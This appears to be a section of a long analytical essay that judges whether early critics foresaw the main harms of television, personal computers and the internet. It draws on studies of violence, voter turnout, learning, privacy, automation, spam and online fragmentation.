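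The industry's defence was weak. A vice president of the Columbia Broadcasting System cited a large study of delinquency by Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck, which traced its causes to the family and did not discuss the mass media. The subcommittee pointed out that the Gluecks had never looked at the media, and Sheldon Glueck testified that constant exposure to such material must have an erosive effect on young minds. The senators wanted broadcasters to prove programmes harmless before showing them, as food companies had to do with their products, but admitted that no conclusive study of television's effects on children existed.

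They mentioned a study that had just begun in Britain with money from the Nuffield Foundation. The psychologist Hilde Himmelweit and two colleagues published it in 1958 as *Television and the Child*. They compared children who had television with similar children who did not, and found the viewers no more aggressive. In 1972 a scientific committee advising the US Surgeon General was more concerned. It saw tentative signs that televised violence caused aggression in some children already predisposed to it.

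Later meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have generally found that people who see more violence on screen behave somewhat more aggressively. The link is stronger in laboratory experiments, which usually measure minor acts within minutes of viewing, than in studies of violent crime. Researchers still disagree about how much of the average effect would remain if journals published null results as readily as positive ones. Televised violence probably increases mild aggression in some children, but there is much weaker evidence that it made a generation delinquent, which is what the senators were investigating.

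### Voting and political knowledge

Turnout in American elections fell sharply after 1960, even though education and income, which are usually associated with higher turnout, were rising. In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam blamed television for part of a wider withdrawal from clubs, meetings and public life. Much of his evidence was correlational, and people who watch a lot of television might have participated less anyway.

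Gentzkow avoided this problem by using differences in when television reached each place. The first cities got it more than ten years before the last. Large, rich cities tended to get it first, but the war and a freeze on new licences from 1948 to 1952 made the order partly accidental. Each city's signal also covered small rural counties around it. Gentzkow could therefore compare changes in turnout between similar counties that had received television at different times, which is the two-town method applied to about 3,000 counties.

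Television reduced turnout in midterm congressional elections by about 2 percent per decade in an average county. That would account for half of the fall in midterm turnout since the 1950s. The estimated effect in presidential years was smaller, accounting for about a quarter of the decline, and could have been zero.

The difference between presidential and non-presidential elections may have arisen because people switched from newspapers, which covered local congressional races, to television, which mostly did not. Gentzkow found that newspaper reading and radio listening fell steeply when television arrived. In a 1952 national survey, people in counties with television were less able to name the candidates, especially those for Congress. Gentzkow also looked at television markets with many congressional districts, where a station could give each race little time. In non-presidential years,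 turnout fell more in these markets, as expected, but the survey did not clearly show that people there knew less.

Radio seems to have had the opposite effect. Gentzkow cites research showing that it raised turnout in elections for governor in the 1930s, and suggests this was partly because people can read a newspaper while they listen. Pear's question about sewing in front of the screen concerned the same difference between radio and television.

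Television doesn't always keep voters at home. *The Fox News effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) studied towns that received the Fox News cable channel between 1996 and 2000 and found that the channel affected turnout. Gentzkow describes the effect as an increase, so a channel full of politics may bring people to the polls. If so, the damage in the 1950s came from what viewers gave up for television and from how little local politics it gave them instead, and Pear was right that much depended on the programmes.

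### Learning

The 1961 comparison of two Canadian towns shows what children gave up to watch television. First-graders in the town with television watched for an hour and 40 minutes a day, according to *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2007). Compared with first-graders in the other town, they spent 35 fewer minutes on radio, 33 on play, 13 on sleep and 20 on reading and films. Together that is 101 minutes, almost exactly the time they spent watching. Older children also spent 15 fewer minutes on homework.

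Gentzkow and Shapiro found no sign that television lowered test scores, as less reading and homework might have. They used the same staggered arrival of television and the scores of more than 300,000 American pupils who took tests in 1965. Because the pupils were of different ages, some in a given area had grown up with television and others had not. Each additional year of television before school raised later scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, an effect close to zero. They could rule out a loss of more than about 0.03 standard deviations per year. Even at that rate, five years of television would lower scores by 0.15, still a small effect.

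The gains were largest for children whose families did not speak English at home or whose mothers had not finished high school. Gentzkow and Shapiro suggest that television's effect on learning depends on what it replaces. A child with few books and little conversation at home may learn words from it, while a child whose parents would otherwise have read aloud may learn fewer. They stress that they tested only the long-run effects of watching 1950s television before school age.

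Two later European studies are less reassuring. In *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion*, Hernæs, Markussen and Røed (2019) followed the spread of cable television across Norwegian municipalities. Boys with more exposure to commercial channels did worse on measures of cognitive ability and were less likely to finish high school. The estimated harm was largest for boys from educated families, which fits the idea that the loss depends on what viewing replaces. Girls' high school completion did not suffer. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers reported that television displaced reading more among boys than among girls.

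In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), Durante, Pinotti and Tesei studied Italy, where Silvio Berlusconi's private channels reached some areas before others in the early 1980s. People who watched this all-entertainment television as children grew up less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded. Those with early access were also more likely to vote for Berlusconi's party when he first stood for office in 1994, and the effect lasted for five elections.

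The American, Norwegian and Italian results can all be true. Early American television replaced much radio listening, and some children may have learned more from it than they would have on the street. The commercial channels in Norway and Italy arrived where people already had television, and offered more light entertainment. This would mean that television weakens learning under some conditions and helps it under others.

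### Political influence and physical inactivity

The Italian study also partly supports Waldrop and Borkin's warning about control, since an owner of television stations gained political power and kept it for years. But Waldrop and Borkin expected propaganda, while Durante and colleagues attribute the advantage to game shows and similar entertainment, which left viewers more open to a populist. The American case is closer to what Waldrop and Borkin described. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News gave Republicans between 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points of the presidential vote in the towns that carried it, enough to matter in a close election. They could not tell whether it had misled viewers or given rational voters new information for a time, so the effect may not have been entirely harmful.

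Illness from sitting still could plausibly be television's main harm if harm is measured in lives lost, because inactivity contributes to common fatal diseases. A survey of 622 Boston children in 1950 and 1951 found that those with television played less actively and went to bed nearly half an hour later than similar children without it. Scientific American cites a health website's statement that children who regularly watch more than four hours a day are more likely to be overweight. But heavier children may choose to watch more, and families that allow four hours of television may also eat differently, so this correlation does not establish how many deaths television caused.

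People commonly worried that television made viewers inactive, but mostly after sets had arrived. Leick's *Television* (2019) describes 1950s articles about children who no longer went outdoors. Earlier, in 1932, Dunlap had written happily of an "armchair civilization".

### How the forecasts score

| Possible dominant harm | Measure that favours it | Arnheim in 1935 | Other warnings and hopes |
|---|---|---|---|
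| Weaker thinking and learning | Size of effect | Ranked hit | Cutten expected wider education |
| Less political knowledge and voting | Size of effect | Listed hit, at best | Roosevelt and Barton expected the reverse |
| Political power for owners | Size of effect | Miss | Ranked hit for Waldrop and Borkin |
| Aggression | Public concern | Miss | Senate witnesses stressed it, but late |
| Illness from inactivity | Lives lost, if television is a cause | Miss | Cutten foresaw the sitting and approved |

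Arnheim's forecast does well only if television's main harm is to the mind. He spent most of his argument on that danger and discussed the solitary viewer in a shorter passage at the end. He never suggested that people would stop voting, and even hoped that watching parliament would make citizens feel closer to public affairs. The hit listed in the second row depends on treating less time with other people and lower voter turnout as parts of one decline in civic life.

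His forecast was also so vague that a study finding no harm could hardly have refuted it. He gave no date, did not say how to measure whether minds were shrinking, and said that television would enrich people if they learned to master it.

Arnheim was partly right about the mechanism. Television displaced the written word, and viewers knew less about the candidates on their ballots. But he blamed the nature of pictures, whereas the American evidence suggests the causes were the loss of newspapers and a lack of local news. His remedy, a commentator, therefore cannot help voters with a congressional race that the station never covers.

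The loss of political knowledge and turnout is probably the best supported of the harms in the table, because Gentzkow had a credible comparison and direct evidence of how it happened. If that loss is taken as the main harm, nobody in the 1930s scored a ranked hit, though Arnheim came closest. Readers who give more weight to the Norwegian and Italian results would rate him higher, while those most concerned about media ownership would prefer Waldrop and Borkin.

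Violence is television's main harm if we measure harm by public concern, but that measure gives too much credit to the critics who warned about it. A loud enough warning creates concern, which is then counted as evidence that the warning was right. Legal action is a similarly flawed measure, since it would favour X-rays from television sets, which led to a recall and a federal law although they caused no known injuries.

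## Did anyone foresee the main harm of personal computers?

Critics were warning about computers long before ordinary people owned them. In the 1960s computers filled whole rooms and belonged to institutions such as government departments, banks and universities, and critics worried about what those owners would do to everyone else. Companies began selling small computers to households in the late 1970s, and many of the newer fears were about the people using them. The Census Bureau found a computer in 8 percent of American households in 1984 and in 51 percent in August 2000. Because home computers spread so gradually, even a warning from the early 1990s can count as an early forecast, provided that the harm wasn't already in the news.

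A warning about the older machines is a forecast about personal computers only if the same harm followed the computer into homes and offices.

### The national data centre

In April 1965 a committee led by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles proposed that the US government set up a national data centre for researchers. According to *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus, 2013), the problem was that twenty federal agencies held more than 600 major data sets, on about 100 million punched cards and 30,000 tapes, and researchers often didn't know what existed. Edgar Dunn, a consultant to the government's Budget Bureau, thought that storing all this in one place would achieve little unless researchers could connect the records of different agencies to see, for example, whether people who had taken a training course later earned more.

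Critics feared this feature because a system that connects the records of thousands of people for a study can also connect everything about one of them. At hearings in the summer of 1966, Ruggles, Dunn and their allies could not explain how their centre would differ from a machine for compiling dossiers. Cornelius Gallagher, the congressman who led the House hearings, accepted that they did not want dossiers, but asked what an innocent statistical centre might become as officials kept adding to it. He later named five dangers: errors in the data, distortions caused by faulty machines, misuse by staff, misuse by people with remote access, and broken promises of confidentiality.

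The press was less careful. Time wrote that critics saw the centre as a "computerized fact vampire", and newspapers wrote of Big Brother and totalitarianism. In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the centre until experts had worked out how to protect privacy, and the government never built it.

Two law professors gave the critics their main arguments. Alan Westin of Columbia University, in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), defined privacy as people's claim to control what others learn about them, and how and when. On this definition, a patient loses privacy when a hospital passes a diagnosis to an employer, even if the employer does nothing with it. Arthur Miller of the University of Michigan came closer to a prediction. In a 1967 article, excerpted in Ius Mentis' *Pamflet tegen de bewaarplicht, uit 1967(!)* (2008), he argued that a central computer might become the heart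 of a surveillance system because it would keep taking in information and never lose any. He also argued that the technology was changing too fast for any line between statistics and intelligence to hold, and that even a harmless data centre could be a "foot in the door".

Holt, in *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?*, argues that the campaign backfired. Congress worried so much about the government that it neglected business, and private companies became the chief keepers of Americans' personal data. This criticism fits Congress better than the people who warned it. Miller (1969), in *Personal Privacy in the Computer Age*, wrote that computers might need to be regulated in both the public and private sectors. Gallagher told a magazine that credit bureaus, hospitals and police departments were filling hundreds of small data centres, which could later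 be linked as the early railways had been. Paul Baran, one of the engineers behind the design of the internet, testified that many large computers could endanger privacy if they were connected, which was closer to what happened than Miller's single central machine.

Congress also gave business some attention, regulating credit bureaus in 1970, four years before the Privacy Act gave people rights over their federal records. Nobody can show that companies would have collected less data if the government had built its proposed data centre.

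Westin also checked whether the fears were coming true. For a National Academy of Sciences project that reported in 1972, he and Michael Baker studied organisations that had moved their records to computers. Critics had expected these organisations to ask more intrusive questions, share files more widely and become more secretive. Westin and Baker found none of these changes yet, so anyone scoring the privacy warnings at that point would have called them false alarms. Most organisations were still doing what they had done with paper, because of cost, law and habit.

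### The Triple Revolution

Other critics expected computers to take people's jobs. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of scholars and activists that included the chemist Linus Pauling, sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson. It described three revolutions, in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the committee's term for combining computers with self-regulating machines. The committee was most concerned with cybernation, which it thought would produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour.

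Its argument depended on most people getting their income from a job. If machines take the jobs, the people who lose them can't buy what the machines make. Factories then stand partly idle, so other workers lose their jobs too, and a permanently poor and jobless class forms despite enormous productive capacity. The committee proposed giving every family an adequate income as a right, whether or not anyone in it worked.

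The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution supported this with figures. Output per hour had risen by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than before. Official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent in the 1960s, and the committee thought that about 8 million people without jobs wanted work, twice the official count. It calculated that between 1957 and 1962, private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs through its own efforts. The committee expected that if machines spread to services, as many experts predicted, private employers would add no significant number of jobs in the coming years.

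This forecast was specific enough to test, and it soon proved wrong. Conversable Economist's *Automation and job loss the fears of 1964* (2014) puts unemployment at about 5.0 percent in August 1964 and 3.8 percent in February 1966, when a national commission on automation reported. Private employers added more than nine million jobs between 1964 and 1969. A large tax cut and spending on the Vietnam War helped, so the boom doesn't prove that computers destroyed no jobs. But it does contradict the committee's claim that the usual ways of raising demand could no longer bring full employment.

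The committee was more perceptive about who would lose out. It cited the labour secretary, Willard Wirtz, who thought that new machines had, on average, the skills of a high school graduate. He feared that the country would split into people with skills that employers wanted and people shut out of economic life.

### Videotex and the home of 1998

Around 1980 many observers expected information services to reach homes through the television set. With two-way services, called videotex, a household would send requests over a telephone line or cable and read the answers on a screen. Teletext was a simpler one-way service that arrived with the television signal.

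Qube, an early interactive cable system in Columbus, Ohio, already showed how much such equipment could reveal. Every six seconds it checked each home and recorded whether the set was on, which channel it was showing and which button someone had last pressed. In November 1981 The Christian Science Monitor's *An invasion of privacy; Home computers, cable TV* warned of constant monitoring, interception of messages, use of the data for other purposes, and the merging of scattered facts into a profile of the household. An insurer, for example, might raise a family's premium after learning of a medical emergency. Qube might also collect information useful to its parent companies, one of which was American Express. The threat described here came far more from a company selling entertainment than from the government.

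*Teletext and Videotex in the United States* (Tydeman, Lipinski and colleagues, 1982), the Institute for the Future's report for the National Science Foundation, was the fullest forecast of the period. Kelly graded it "KINDA". It appeared the following June and cost $226,000, according to Library Technology Guides. Tydeman, Lipinski and colleagues used "videotex" to mean any system that brings electronic information into the home, and imagined American life in 1998. Their social forecasts are easier to judge than their estimate of how many homes would have videotex.

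Researchers quoted in Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today's digital world* made many good predictions. They expected programmers, analysts and other information workers to work from home without fixed hours. People would bank from home and order music and video on demand. They would form relationships around shared interests and skills, and their ties with traditional peers might break down. News bulletins could cover only the subjects a household cared about, and publishers would no longer need to offer variety or objectivity. The systems that brought information in would also carry "a stream of information out of the home" about what its occupants liked and did.

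According to a New York Times report reproduced in the HUMAN-NETS Digest (1982), an electronic newsletter, the researchers expected the speed of the service's spread to depend mainly on advertisers' willingness to pay for it. They also feared "new dangers of manipulation or social engineering" for political or economic gain. So they had identified a commercial sponsor, a supply of personal data and a risk of manipulation, all of which later mattered on the internet.

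They did worst on politics. They imagined electronic referenda deciding routine questions and voters forming networks behind hundreds of slates of candidates, which might end the two-party system. The United States still has two dominant parties and no regular national referenda. Cheap communication helped people organise, but it did not change the winner-take-all elections that favour two large parties. They also thought that a home computer would order potatoes and paper towels by itself, and that elderly people who could earn money at a terminal might be welcomed back into the extended family. Neither became common in the period they described.

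The forecasters did not rank any harm first. *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned* (Walton, 1982) reports that they expected privacy, equal access and consumer protection to become more important as the systems spread, and that they said few of these issues were new. They gave privacy and manipulation some prominence but did not estimate how likely or serious either would be, so their privacy warning is a listed hit. The passage about the stream of data is impressive, but it is one of many predictions in a 314-page book.

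Lauren Weinstein, a computer specialist at UCLA, replied in the same newsletter within days. He pointed out that if 40 percent of homes had two-way services by the end of the century, most homes still would not. He doubted that advertisers would cover the cost, so he expected customers to pay, and society to divide into those who could afford the services and those who couldn't. He was wrong about advertising in the long run, but the division did appear. In 2000, the Census Bureau found that 88 percent of families earning $75,000 or more had a computer, compared with about three in ten families earning less than $25,000.

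### Radiation, compulsion and crime

Office workers feared more immediate harm from computer terminals, which contained picture tubes like those in television sets. Around 1980, several offices in the United States and Canada reported clusters of miscarriages or birth defects among women who used the terminals. At the Toronto Star, four of seven pregnant women in one department had babies with defects.

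Such clusters are alarming, but some occur by chance. If 15 percent of recognised pregnancies end in miscarriage and eight women in an office are pregnant in the same year, the chance that at least four of them miscarry is about 2 percent. Among 1,000 such offices, about 20 would have a cluster like this even if the screens were harmless, and people in those 20 offices would be the ones to contact a newspaper.

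Two studies properly tested the fear that computer terminals caused miscarriages. In 1988 Marilyn Goldhaber and colleagues questioned 1,583 pregnant women in northern California and found that those who used terminals for more than 20 hours a week had about 1.8 times the odds of miscarriage. But women who had miscarried may have remembered their screen time differently, and heavy users may have had more stressful jobs. In 1991 Teresa Schnorr and colleagues at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health compared telephone operators who used picture-tube terminals with operators who did similar work on equipment without such tubes. Across 882 pregnancies, the terminal users had 0.93 times the odds of miscarriage. The margin of error ran from 0.63 to 1.38, which rules out a doubling but not a small increase. Schnorr's design is stronger because the two groups' jobs were so alike.

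Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described compulsive computer use in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He wrote about young men who programmed until they nearly dropped, neglected food and washing, and resembled compulsive gamblers. He thought the computer attracted them because it let them control a small world completely. But he was describing people he had seen in university computer centres, and he didn't claim that the general public would behave the same way. His main fear was that people would hand computers decisions that need human judgment. In 1989 the psychologist Margaret Shotton published a study of people in Britain who considered themselves dependent on computers. She concluded that most were getting satisfaction from a hobby that suited their existing temperament.

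Early warnings about computer crime mostly concerned insiders. Donn Parker of the Stanford Research Institute collected cases for *Crime by Computer* (1976), many of which involved trusted employees who used company computers to steal from their employers. Personal computers created a different risk, because their owners copied and exchanged programs with little protection. In 1983 Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, wrote a program that copied itself into other programs, and found that it could gain full control of a shared computer within an hour. In a 1984 paper, "Computer Viruses", he warned that such programs could spread through networks much as disease spreads through a population.

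### Which harm was largest?

By size of effect, wage inequality has the strongest claim to be the main harm. Alan Krueger, an economist at Princeton, estimated in 1993 that Americans who used a computer at work earned 10 to 15 percent more than similar workers who did not. This seemed to show that computers were widening pay gaps, but John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke found nearly as large a wage premium among German workers for using a pencil. Using a pencil doesn't raise pay by that much, but better-paid people are more likely to have jobs that involve one, and the same could be true of computers.

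Later studies looked at tasks instead. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in 2003 that computers replace people in work that follows explicit rules, such as bookkeeping, and make analysts and managers more productive. They found that industries that computerised faster cut routine work faster, and estimated that this shift in tasks could explain about 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2022) attributed 50 to 70 percent of the change in the American wage structure since 1980 to falling relative wages among groups who did routine work in industries that automated quickly. Their estimate includes robots and other machinery, so the personal computer's share must be smaller. David Card and John DiNardo questioned whether computers explain the rise in inequality, because it was fastest in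 the early 1980s, when few workers had a computer, and slowed in the 1990s, when many did.

The best evidence on privacy is about the large computers that Gallagher feared. In a 2013 study, the Federal Trade Commission helped about 1,000 consumers check their credit reports. About one in five had an error that a credit bureau then corrected, and about one in twenty had an error serious enough that they might have paid more for a loan. Errors in the data were first on Gallagher's list. Personal computers widened access to such records. In 1990 the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced a disc for the Macintosh with names, addresses and estimated incomes from 80 million households. They cancelled it in January 1991 after about 30,000 people complained. But few researchers have managed to measure how much worse off people are when companies know more about them, and most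 later data collection happened over the internet.

Malicious software has cost a great deal of money, though the totals are unreliable. The White House put the damage from one 2017 attack, NotPetya, at $10 billion. Companies that sell protection have often exaggerated the threat. In 1992 John McAfee, whose company sold antivirus software, suggested that a virus called Michelangelo might strike as many as five million computers on 6 March. Later estimates put the number infected at 10,000 to 20,000. Viruses spread slowly until networks became common, because they travelled mainly on floppy disks. The largest losses, like those from online fraud, are due as much to the internet as to the computer.

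Strain injury is the most ordinary candidate for the main harm of personal computers, and the most closely tied to the machine. Fredric Gerr and colleagues followed 632 newly hired computer users in Atlanta and reported in 2002 that more than half developed pain or similar symptoms in the neck, shoulders, arms or hands within a year. The study had no comparison group without computers, and most of the symptoms were not disabling. American employers reported about 23,000 disorders from repeated movement in 1982 and 332,000 in 1994, but many of the people affected worked in meatpacking and car factories, and the number then fell while computer use kept rising. A 2003 Danish study of nearly 7,000 workers found no link between keyboard use and carpal tunnel syndrome, a painful nerve condition in the wrist, although heavy mouse use may have raised the risk.

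| Possible dominant harm | Measure that favours it | Nearest early forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage inequality | Size of effect | Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution | Miss, but partly right about the losers |
| Loss of privacy | Public concern and legal action | Gallagher and Miller; later Tydeman and colleagues | Ranked hit for large computers; listed hit for home systems |
| Malicious software | Money lost | Cohen | Ranked hit, in a paper about one danger |
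| Strain injury | Money lost, counting lost work | None clearly before the first cases | No hit |

Wage inequality is probably the largest of these harms, but it is the least like a harm of a medium, because it comes from computers doing work rather than from people exchanging information. The 1964 committee expected the least educated to lose their jobs for good. Most people kept working, but many clerks and factory workers moved to worse-paid service jobs, which the committee had expected machines to take over next. The guaranteed income the committee proposed would still have helped these workers.

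If loss of privacy is the main harm, the critics of the 1960s foresaw it very well. They identified it early, ranked it above other harms and explained that linking records would cause it. This counts for less as a forecast about personal computers, which they did not have in mind. The Christian Science Monitor's 1981 warning was more relevant to home use. It correctly described how a company would turn routine data into a household profile, but it covered no other danger.

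People who feared office terminals came close to giving a useful warning by accident. When federal investigators examined several workplaces around San Francisco at the start of the 1980s, they found negligible radiation but many clerks with sore eyes, necks and backs. The clerks needed better chairs, adjustable desks and more breaks.

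## Did anyone foresee the main harm of the internet?

In the early 1990s, many people who wrote about the internet expected it to strengthen democracy. According to the Texas Observer (1994), Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, hoped the network would become a democratic Eden. He considered access to information a natural right of anyone with a computer and a modem, much as Thomas Jefferson had considered land a natural right of the American farmer. Karpf, Jackson and Miller, in a retrospective for the Social Science Research Council, argue that such hopes failed because forecasters ignored existing power and how financial pressures would shape the technology. Critics who raised these subjects at the time were treated as spoilsports.

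The Census Bureau found that 18 percent of American households had internet access in 1997 and about half had it by September 2001, so anything published in the mid-1990s counts as early.

### The pornography scare

The most prominent fear of those years was that children would find pornography online. On 3 July 1995 Time ran a cover story on "cyberporn" by Philip Elmer-DeWitt. It relied on a study by Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University, who had examined about 900,000 sexually explicit pictures, stories and film clips. Rimm also looked at Usenet, a large collection of public discussion groups, and reported that 83.5 percent of the pictures in the groups that stored images were pornographic.

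Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak, who taught marketing at Vanderbilt University, soon showed that Rimm's study was weak evidence about the internet. Most of his material came from private adult bulletin boards, which customers dialled directly and paid for by credit card, and the 83.5 percent figure described only a few Usenet groups. According to Time's own article, the groups with pornographic images accounted for about 3 percent of Usenet messages, and Usenet made up 11.5 percent of internet traffic. Multiplying the two gives about a third of 1 percent of internet traffic.

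Senator Charles Grassley nevertheless told the Senate that 83.5 percent of all photographs on the internet were pornographic. In February 1996 Congress made it a crime to show minors "indecent" material online, and in June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down that part of the law.

Rimm's bad study doesn't prove that the fear was groundless. When David Finkelhor and colleagues surveyed 1,501 young internet users in 1999 and 2000, a quarter had come across unwanted sexual pictures in the past year, and about 6 percent had found the experience distressing. It is much harder to say whether the pictures did lasting damage. The 1995 debate was mostly about what children might see, but adults who abuse children to make and sell images do far worse harm. In 2023 the American clearinghouse for such material received more than 36 million reports of suspected exploitation, though many concern the same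 images, so the figure is not a count of victims.

### Agre on capture

Philip Agre, a computer scientist at the University of California, was more interested in the records that computers keep. His *Surveillance and capture* (1994) contrasts two ways of thinking about privacy. Most critics pictured a secret police force watching people go about their lives, which Agre called the surveillance model. In his view, computer systems usually reorganise an activity so that a machine can follow each step as it happens. He called this capture and thought the surveillance model missed it.

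A library shows how capture works. Agre (2001), in *Changing Places*, sets it out in five stages:

1. An analyst breaks borrowing down into things, such as readers and books, and actions, such as checking a book out, returning it or declaring it missing.
2. The analyst writes a "grammar", a set of rules for the order in which those actions may occur. Nobody can return a book that is not out on loan, for example.
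3. The library makes people follow the rules, perhaps with a theft detector and a guard at the door.
4. It puts bar codes on the books and scans them at each loan.
5. The records pile up, and people find new uses for them, which may include giving advice, checking quality, marketing and surveillance.

This library's staff only wanted to know where the books were, but they now have a list of what each reader is curious about. Readers still have a good deal of freedom. *How platforms shape the parameters of agency* (Carrigan, 2023) quotes a passage in which Agre compares them to speakers of English, who can produce an endless variety of sentences as long as they use the available words and grammar.

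Agre's account fits the web even better than it fits a library. He observed that anything people do entirely through a computer is easy to record, because their commands already match the grammar. In 1994, the year of his paper, an engineer at the browser company Netscape invented the cookie, a small file that lets a website recognise a returning browser. One of its first uses was to keep track of what a customer had put in an online shop's basket. Within a few years, advertising companies were using cookies to follow people from one site to another. This is the last of Agre's stages, in which a record made for one purpose is used for another. In a note circulated in May 1996 and reproduced in *Background Notes*, Agre raised the same concern about electronic road tolls, whose records could show where drivers had been.

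Many companies do now collect such records. Timothy Libert examined a million popular websites in 2015 and found that nearly nine in ten passed information about visitors to outside companies, with an average of nine outside domains per site. This is much closer to Agre's picture of many separate recorders than to Big Brother. But the older model fits better in one respect, because most people have no idea which companies are tracking them on a web page, whereas a library's bar codes are in plain view.

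The damage is harder to measure than the tracking. In 2019, 81 percent of Americans said in a poll that the risks of companies collecting data about them outweighed the benefits, but the poll didn't measure what they had lost. The best evidence of a concrete loss comes from 2021, when Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Bo Bian and colleagues found that complaints about financial fraud then fell more in parts of the United States where more people had iPhones, with a 10 percent higher share of iPhone users associated with a reduction of about 3 percent. If that is right, part of the harm of commercial surveillance is counted as fraud, because detailed personal data is also useful to criminals.

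The Washington Post's *He predicted the dark side of the Internet 30 years ago* (2021) credits Agre with foreseeing that many organisations, each with its own purpose, would gather data about everything in society, and that people would willingly hand it over. He deserves the praise for describing how this would happen. But *Surveillance and capture* largely analysed systems that already existed. It did not estimate how much harm they would do, and because it was only about privacy, it did not compare that harm with others. If commercial surveillance is the internet's main harm, Agre ranked it first only in the sense that he wrote about no other harm, just as Mary Preston wrote only about radio thrillers.

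Justin Hall, who kept one of the first online diaries, gave a less famous but more direct warning about advertising in a 1995 essay quoted by Elon University. He wrote that if advertising took over, people would receive more personalised mail from products than from other people. "They will know us, and they will manipulate us," he wrote. Hall did not explain how advertisers would collect the data, but he foresaw that they would want it in order to manipulate people.

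### Agre on junk mail

Agre was much less perceptive about how internet users would govern themselves. In his newsletter, The Network Observer (March 1994), he discussed the internet as a commons, a resource that many people share. Some users feared that advertisers would bury them in junk email. He replied that there were things to worry about, but "in my view this isn't one of them". Users had already stopped several outbreaks by flooding the advertisers with angry complaints, and he expected community standards to work better than laws. In a talk the same month, recorded by Elon University, he said that such self-regulation would help preserve the net as a space for rebuilding democracy.

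A month later two Arizona lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, posted an advertisement for immigration services to thousands of Usenet groups. Readers responded much as Agre had described. They sent so many complaints that the servers of the lawyers' internet provider crashed repeatedly, and the provider closed the account. But Canter and Siegel said the advertisement had brought in $100,000 of business, and they wrote a book telling others how to do the same. By 2010 the security company Symantec estimated that almost nine in ten emails were spam.

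Agre had explained in the same article why this might happen. He wrote that reputation restrains people whose lives are closely intertwined, as in a small town. Senders of junk mail can hide their names, have no neighbours on the network and need hardly any customers. In 2008 Californian researchers took over part of a criminal network that advertised a fake pharmacy, and found that nearly 350 million emails produced 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.5 million. A campaign can continue despite complaints as long as the profit on one sale exceeds the cost of sending 12.5 million emails.

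Agre's confidence did not last. He returned to the subject in *Yesterday's tomorrow* (Agre, 1998), which begins with a federal prosecutor's call about a young man who had emailed ethnic slurs to sixty Asian-American students. Felix Stalder forwarded the essay to a mailing list and introduced it as part of a shift away from utopian ideas about cyberspace.

### A model of fragmentation

Many optimists also expected the internet to bring people from different backgrounds together. Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson, economists at MIT, doubted that this would happen automatically. They presented their argument at a conference in December 1996, as their *Electronic Communities* records, and published a fuller version the next year.

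In *Electronic Communities* (1997), Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson point out that the internet can connect a person to millions of others but doesn't give anyone more time. Before the internet, whom people met depended on where they lived. A baker in a small town knew the butcher and the brewer because they were nearby. Once distance stops mattering, they argue, people have to choose their contacts some other way and may choose people like themselves.

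The model describes each person by a profile, a list of how much they know, or can learn from their contacts, about each subject. It measures the overlap between two profiles, P and Q, by multiplying them entry by entry, adding up the results and dividing by the lengths of both lists:

overlap = (P · Q) / (|P| × |Q|)

The answer is 1 when two people know about the same subjects in the same proportions, and 0 when they have nothing in common.

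Suppose everyone starts with one unit of knowledge about their own trade and has time to talk to two people. In a small town, the baker talks to a butcher and a brewer, so the baker's knowledge profile for baking, meat and beer is (1, 1, 1). The butcher talks to a baker and a brewer and has the same profile, so the overlap between their profiles is 1.

When the internet arrives, each of them replaces one local contact with a distant colleague in the same trade. The remaining contact from outside the trade is equally likely to come from either of the other two trades, so on average the baker's profile is now (2, 0.5, 0.5) and the butcher's is (0.5, 2, 0.5). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25. The product of the lengths is 4.5, so the overlap has fallen to 0.5. If both replace their last outside contact with a colleague as well, the profiles become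 (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), and the overlap falls to 0 without either having to dislike the other. The baker then knows far more about bread than before but nothing about meat.

Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's example has twelve people of three types. When everyone moves from local contacts to contacts of their own type, the average overlap between pairs of people falls from 0.77 to 0.27. It stays above zero because the average includes pairs of the same type. A second index, which measures how separate the groups' memberships are, rises from 0.35 to 1, meaning that the groups share no members.

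More time online would not necessarily help. If the baker could manage six contacts and chose six bakers, the overlap with the butcher would still be 0. Even people with no preference for their own kind can drift apart if there are enough subjects. For people who choose contacts at random, the expected overlap between two different types is

(C² + 2C) / (C² + 2C + T),

where C is the number of contacts and T the number of subjects. With 20 contacts and 100 subjects it is about 0.81. With 20 contacts and 1,000 subjects it is about 0.31.

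But in this model, fragmentation follows only if people want a narrower range of contacts than their surroundings already give them. A baker in a town of bakers and a butcher in a town of butchers begin with an overlap of 0. If both use the internet to meet people from the other two trades, their overlap rises to 1. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson state explicitly that they do not claim greater connection must divide people. The 2005 version of their paper, *Global Village or Cyber-Balkans*, concludes that community boundaries come to depend mainly on people's preferences rather than on geography or technology.

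Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson had reasons to expect people's interests to narrow online. A federal court had just found that internet users seldom encounter content by accident. That finding helped defeat the pornography law, but it also suggested that people would lose chance encounters with unfamiliar ideas. Pursuing an interest can also narrow it, as when someone who likes wine joins a group of enthusiasts and ends up caring only about fine burgundy. And software might filter what people see, with or without their consent. They expected scattered militia members to find one another as easily as particle physicists did, and thought that some would then become more extreme.

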